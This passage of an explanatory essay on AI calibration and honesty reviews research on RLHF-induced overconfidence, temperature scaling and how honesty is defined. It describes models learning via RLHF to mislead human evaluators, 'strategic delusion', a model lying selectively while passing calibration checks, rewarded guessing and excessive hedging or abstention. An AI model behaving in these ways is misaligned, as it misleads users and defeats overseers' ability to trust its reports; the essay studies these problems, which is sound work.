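Later work supports the first half of the 2022 finding, that base models are often well calibrated and that training on preferences makes them overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which documented how RLHF affected that model's calibration, as evidence that such training can harm calibration even when it improves accuracy. Guande He and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in aligned models on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 4B also fits the pattern, as it is poorly calibrated after assistant training compared with its base version.

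Nakkiran and colleagues ran the widest test, measuring calibration on written answers instead of option letters. They asked a model each question 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and how often that group's answer was right as its accuracy. They did this for more than 650 combinations of model, test and answer style, with models of up to 72 billion parameters.

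Nearly all base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. The trend with size that Kadavath and colleagues saw on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't appear here. Many models with further training were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

These models differ in many ways, so comparing three models from one lineage gives better evidence about the cause. The first was the base model Mistral 7B, and the second was a version trained to follow instructions by imitating examples. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate preference model. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version was significantly worse. Learning from examples uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining and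 DPO doesn't, so the result fits the theory that this loss keeps models calibrated. This is only one lineage, though, and under the theory, training like DPO removes the guarantee of calibration but doesn't necessarily destroy it.

### Whether one temperature is still enough

The second half of the 2022 finding, that one temperature works across tasks, has held up less well. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested it on four assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one with RLHF. They fitted a temperature to each model twice, once on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies, and once on multiple-choice questions, then measured the ECE on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other sets.

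| Model | No correction | Fitted on general instructions | Fitted on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on the same kind of question reduced every model's calibration error, often by a lot. One fitted on general instructions made two of the four models worse and left Mistral-7B with an ECE of 0.274. Similarly, in 2020, a temperature fitted on ordinary questions hardly helped RoBERTa on harder ones.

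This is a harder test than the one in 2022 because the general instructions differ from the test in format as well as subject. Jin and colleagues also picked these four models because they were notably badly calibrated, and they were proposing a rival method, which changes the model itself during training to make its predictions less concentrated. Their method did better than the transferred temperature on three of the four models, but on familiar questions the plain temperature had a lower ECE on all four.

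The size of the problem also depends on how the model answers. Jin and colleagues tested the same assistants on TriviaQA, using the agreement among several written answers as the confidence. Without correction, Mistral-7B had an error of 0.074 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.335 on multiple-choice questions. Vicuna-7B had a larger error on TriviaQA (0.142) than on multiple-choice questions (0.058). The two measures aren't the same, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a correction strong enough for Mistral's option letters would probably be far too strong for its written answers.

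Step-by-step reasoning further weakens the case for a single temperature, because it can cause underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8k, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many individual attempts went wrong and ended in other answers. If 60% of the attempts agree on an answer that is nearly always correct, the model's confidence is 60% and its accuracy is close to 100%. Within a single attempt the problem is overconfidence, as with the extreme step-by-step labels in Constitutional AI.

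Models with further training were also underconfident on GSM8k when they reasoned, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which is mostly competition problems. The two sets need opposite corrections, although both contain mathematics problems that the models answer in the same way. A temperature above 1 would make the answers more varied and probably increase the underconfidence on GSM8k.

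Temperature scaling is still a good repair when the model is open and the kind of question is known. Jin and colleagues used 1,000 questions for calibration in their matched test. The evidence does not support using 2.5, or any other fixed value, as a general setting for today's assistants.

Outside researchers can't repeat the 2022 experiment on the largest commercial models, because they mostly can't see the token probabilities. They can still sample many answers or ask the model how confident it is. Neither method gives option probabilities that can be adjusted directly with a temperature, but a stated percentage can be rescaled in the same way if there are enough graded answers to fit the correction.

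## Why calibration was treated as a question of honesty

Both 2022 studies present calibration as part of making AI systems honest. This use of "honest" is unusual, because people normally call someone who is sure of a falsehood mistaken, not dishonest. The two groups drew on papers from late 2021 that define honesty differently, and each added its own definition.

### What "honest" means in these studies

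Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated three properties of an AI system. One of them, Owain Evans, later co-wrote the GPT-3 study. For every claim S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. A system that states nothing is honest and truthful by default. Calibration is not part of these definitions, but it appears in a longer list of what a "broadly truthful" system should do, along with not using true statements to mislead and being open about the limits of its knowledge.

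In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic treated calibration as part of honesty. By their definition, an honest assistant gives accurate information, is well calibrated (for example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence), and expresses its uncertainty without misleading people. It must also be honest about its own abilities and knowledge, so giving the answers a humble, honest expert would give isn't enough.

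Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate in ordinary language everything it represents internally, and doesn't misrepresent its internal states. Kadavath and colleagues say they are not attempting a precise taxonomy, and use honesty as an umbrella term for five overlapping ideas: truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability (whether a model reveals its thinking completely and faithfully) and non-deceptiveness (whether it avoids learning to lie, for example when people's preferences reward pleasant misconceptions).

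These definitions lead to different conclusions even in simple cases. Suppose a model is always certain about the order of the US presidents, is often wrong, and tells a user that James Monroe was the third. The model is honest by the definition in *Truthful AI*, because it believes what it says. It doesn't violate Lin and colleagues' definition either, since it has no doubt to conceal. The answer does violate the Anthropic assistant's standard, and under the umbrella term the model fails on truthfulness and calibration but not necessarily on non-deceptiveness.

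Calibration bears on honesty because a flat statement usually implies confidence. Evans and colleagues suggest that a statement more likely to be true than false could still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. Lin and colleagues add that calibrated statements show users how far to trust claims that nobody can check yet, such as economic forecasts. They also see a safety benefit, since an honest model could report a misinformed or malign internal state, and people could then act on the warning.

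### From calibration to honest reports

Together, the two studies suggest that a system can report its confidence honestly only if its confidence is accurate, and that good calibration is evidence that it is accurate. They also suggest that the system can put this confidence into words and that this ability carries over to new questions.

Kadavath and colleagues write that honest systems must "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence". A model's evaluation can be accurate without being faithful, or the reverse. The table shows four invented models that each answer correctly 70% of the time. Internal confidence is what researchers would find if they could measure a model's confidence directly.

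| Model | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Share of answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and open | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Sincere but overconfident | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Bluffer | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Imitator of a calibrated person | 95% | 70% | 70% |

A calibration test compares a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are correct, while a faithfulness test compares it with the model's internal confidence. The open model passes both tests, the imitator passes only the first, and the sincere model passes only the second. If honesty only means saying what one believes, the first step of the argument is false, because the sincere model reports its confidence honestly even though that confidence is off by 25 points. The step is true by definition if honesty also requires accuracy.

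Evans and colleagues give a practical reason to require more than sincerity. If training rewards a system both for a false statement and for honesty, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". The same could happen with confidence. If raters reward replies that sound certain, and a developer penalizes any gap between a model's expressed and internal confidence, training could close the gap by raising the internal confidence. The model would then pass every check of its sincerity, and only comparing its confidence with its accuracy would expose the problem. That comparison also avoids having to decide what a language model believes, which Evans and colleagues consider unclear for systems like GPT-3.

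Lin and colleagues concede that calibration is "compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty", since a model could copy a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They think GPT-3 is unlikely to have done this, because it was calibrated on diverse questions and gets different arithmetic questions wrong than people do. This is a good reason to think that GPT-3 wasn't copying people, but it could instead have copied the success rates in its training labels, which describe types of question rather than doubt about a particular answer.

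*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) raises a broader objection to Anthropic's definition of honesty. A language model chooses words because they are likely to follow the text so far. It can assign a high probability to a reply that contains "I'm not sure", or spread the probability across several replies that all sound confident. Its expressions of doubt therefore reflect the text that usually surrounds a fact rather than its own confidence.

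The objection applies to a model that nobody has trained to report its confidence. It is weaker against training that ties the words to the model's own performance, as Lin and colleagues did with success rates. *SAGE* (2026) instead trains a model's stated uncertainty to match how much its sampled answers to the same prompt vary, and reports less overconfidence on trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Like semantic entropy, this method misses consistent errors, so it makes a model more faithful but not necessarily more accurate. A model with a fixed misconception would end up like the sincere model in the table.

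A model can be perfectly calibrated to what experts believe and still be overconfident about what is true. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 medical claims, and 90 of them agree with the textbooks. If later research overturns ten of those 90 and changes nothing else, the model was right about only 80. No test based on the old textbooks could have detected its overconfidence.

Kadavath and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't distinguish between "the truth" and "what humans say". They describe pretraining as a form of human imitation, and their true/false question is in effect about what people accept as true. TruthfulQA addresses part of the problem, because its correct answers contradict popular beliefs. But people wrote those answers too, so it compares the beliefs of better-informed and worse-informed people. Kadavath and colleagues are more interested in cases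 where an AI system knows something that contradicts or goes beyond human knowledge, which a model can't have learned by imitation.

These cases are also why the fourth step matters. People can grade answers only to questions they can answer themselves, so developers would have to train a system to be honest on those questions and hope it stays honest on the rest. Evans and colleagues compare future evaluators to a hunter-gatherer asked to judge whether birds evolved from dinosaurs.

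The 2022 evidence for this step is thin. P(IK) ranked unfamiliar questions fairly well but was poorly calibrated on them. Kadavath and colleagues note that they studied only five datasets where the model had to produce answers, and Lin and colleagues that the content and format of their questions hardly changed between training and testing. Every question in both studies had a known answer, so the experiments show at most how confidence carries over from one gradable task to another.

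The third step, from an internal signal to words, raises the question of whether the signal counts as a belief. In the experiment with invented names described earlier, a model's activations separated real names from invented ones without error, yet the model still made up an answer. By Lin and colleagues' definition, this model isn't honest, because it fails to communicate something it represents. Evans and colleagues would ascribe a belief to a system only if the belief corresponds to the computations that cause the system's behaviour and helps predict that behaviour. A signal that doesn't stop the model from making things up hardly meets that standard, so by their definition the model may have no belief to contradict.

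They describe a similar problem with a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats a claim that colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied, although nobody there said anything they didn't believe. This is one reason they give for judging AI systems by whether the systems' statements are true.

A model that learns to deceive is the hardest case. Kadavath and colleagues say that their work doesn't address it, and that intentional deception would counteract the simple trends they found. Calibration tests are poorly suited to detecting deception because they average over many answers. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 1,000 answers. Ten are deliberate lies, and it answers the other 990 in good faith and gets 891 right. Its accuracy is 89.1%, 0.9 points below its stated confidence. The standard error for a sample this size is also about 0.9 points, so the gap looks like chance.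 A model could therefore have an excellent calibration score and still lie on the few occasions when it had something to gain. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system whether its earlier statements were misleading, but this requires a system that is already truthful.

### What the temperature result means for users

Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely restored the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF assistants on three evaluations. A single number can't encode which of many answers are doubtful, so that information must already have been in the assistants' probabilities. This suggests that RLHF exaggerated their confidence but left intact much of the information behind it.

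The result doesn't show whether the assistants resembled the bluffer or the sincere model in the table. If their probabilities report some underlying confidence, training left that confidence intact but distorted the report. If the probabilities are the confidence, training made the assistants overconfident but still sincere. The researchers measured only one set of probabilities, so they had no separate measure of confidence to compare it with.

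The repair by itself also doesn't help people who see only text. Suppose an assistant gives one of two options a probability of 99%, and the adjusted figure of 86% is correct. At a temperature of 1, the assistant nearly always replies with its first choice, and the user gets the right answer about 85% of the time with no sign of doubt. If the developer instead sets the temperature to 2.5 for replies, the assistant picks the other option 14% of the time, and the user gets the right answer only 76% of the time, still with no sign of doubt.

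Users would benefit from the adjusted probability only if software displayed it or developers trained the assistant to state it. Kadavath and colleagues had not tried to "distill calibration back into open-ended natural language responses", but hoped later work would. Research that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite suggests that people tend to act on a wrong answer if it sounds confident and double-check a correct one if it sounds hesitant.

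### Human feedback as a teacher of honesty

Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on a set of comparisons that Anthropic had built earlier to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model picked the better reply 86% of the time, while another group had reported that people averaged 75%. In three cases, however, it confidently picked a misleading reply that sounded thorough and sophisticated over one that admitted ignorance.

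In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply apologizes for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other claims to have found the answer on a government website and explains the Electoral College with several mistakes. It gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the correct figures are 538 and 270. The preference model strongly preferred this reply.

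Bai and colleagues think the preference model may have made the mistake because Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading reply themselves, so it probably differed from the model-written replies used in training. The better reply is also of little use, and a capable assistant that gave it would be misrepresenting its own knowledge. Whether "I don't know" is honest depends on whether the model knows the answer, but a preference model reads only the text, so it gives the reply the same score either way. It could learn to favour admissions of ignorance in general, or on questions that look hard, but it can't check whether a particular admission is true.

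Bai and colleagues wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty. They were more hopeful about methods that don't depend on human feedback, since many sources of truth aren't based on human judgement. Even so, RLHF improved their larger models' results on TruthfulQA, and the gain grew with model size. They presumed this was because they had told crowdworkers to choose honest replies.

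*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports the opposite on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell by an average of 25% across all the models and both training algorithms tested. Most of the decrease came from the supervised stage, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Bai and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result measures calibration, only how often the model picks the true option.

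The stronger evidence against human feedback is its effect on the people judging the replies. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize replies that refuse, admit uncertainty or give little information, so models learn to assert things by default. It presents no new data, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured a related effect. The researchers trained models with RLHF on question answering and programming, then had people judge whether the outputs were correct. People's approval rose substantially, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

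| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF on question answering, people accepted about two in three wrong answers. Nobody had asked the models to mislead, and the result doesn't require that they intended to. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" without requiring intent, as a false statement that selection has strongly favoured for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. Training that rewards whatever convinces a rater comes close to this, because a convincing falsehood earns the reward and nothing penalizes its being false.

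### The incentive to guess

Benchmarks may also discourage honesty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make things up because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They say that some errors are unavoidable in pretraining, because a model that can't distinguish false statements from facts will produce some of the false ones, and that these errors persist because most tests are graded like exams where a blank answer earns nothing.

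Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. On an ordinary test, the guesser scores 76 and the other model scores 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score drops to 52 and the other model's stays at 70. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to penalize wrong answers in this way. They argue that adding more tests for made-up answers wouldn't solve the problem, because models would still compete on tests that reward guessing.

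The argument is better at explaining why models guess than why they sound sure. An ordinary test gives the same mark to "Monroe" and "Monroe, but I'm only 20% sure", so a model could hedge every guess without gaining or losing marks. The preferences of human raters are a more likely source of false certainty.

A fixed penalty also assumes how serious errors are. With a penalty of one point, the break-even confidence is 50%, which might suit a trivia game but not a question about drug doses. Scoring a stated confidence with the Brier score lets each user decide how much confidence is enough.

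Models can also hedge too much. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* cites work in which training for "honesty" made models more likely to add expressions of uncertainty to their replies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a model that hedges on everything to be as badly calibrated as one that never hedges, since its hedges carry no information. In an extreme case, one small model learned to abstain on nearly every problem once the penalty for errors was high enough. Rescoring benchmarks gives developers a reason to train models to admit ignorance, but the models still need to know when to do so.

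### What developers report

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense support rescoring and want every benchmark result to include a calibration score beside the main one. They argue that developers train for what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration. They found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, though those reports cover dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration, but later releases did not.

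They describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. They consulted Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026, so the review may not reflect what developers have published since. It also covers only calibration, and a developer can test honesty in other ways, such as by counting how often a model makes up an answer or admits that it doesn't know.

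Counting how often a model declines to answer can't replace a calibration score. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly when they must answer them all, and each declines 10 when allowed to. If the first declines 10 questions it would have got wrong, it is right on 80 of the remaining 90, or 89%. If the second declines 10 at random, it still gets about 80% of the rest right. A report that gave only how often each model declined would make them look equally honest.

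Reporting calibration would take little extra work on most current benchmarks. Researchers need to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right, and tests of multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code already check whether answers are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that reviewers treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method, much like leaving out basic training settings. They also want researchers to standardize the prompts that ask models for their confidence, because the wording affects the result.

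Researchers have not settled how to assign a confidence or a verdict to an open-ended reply as a whole. A page of advice, for example, may contain a dozen claims, some right and some only partly right.
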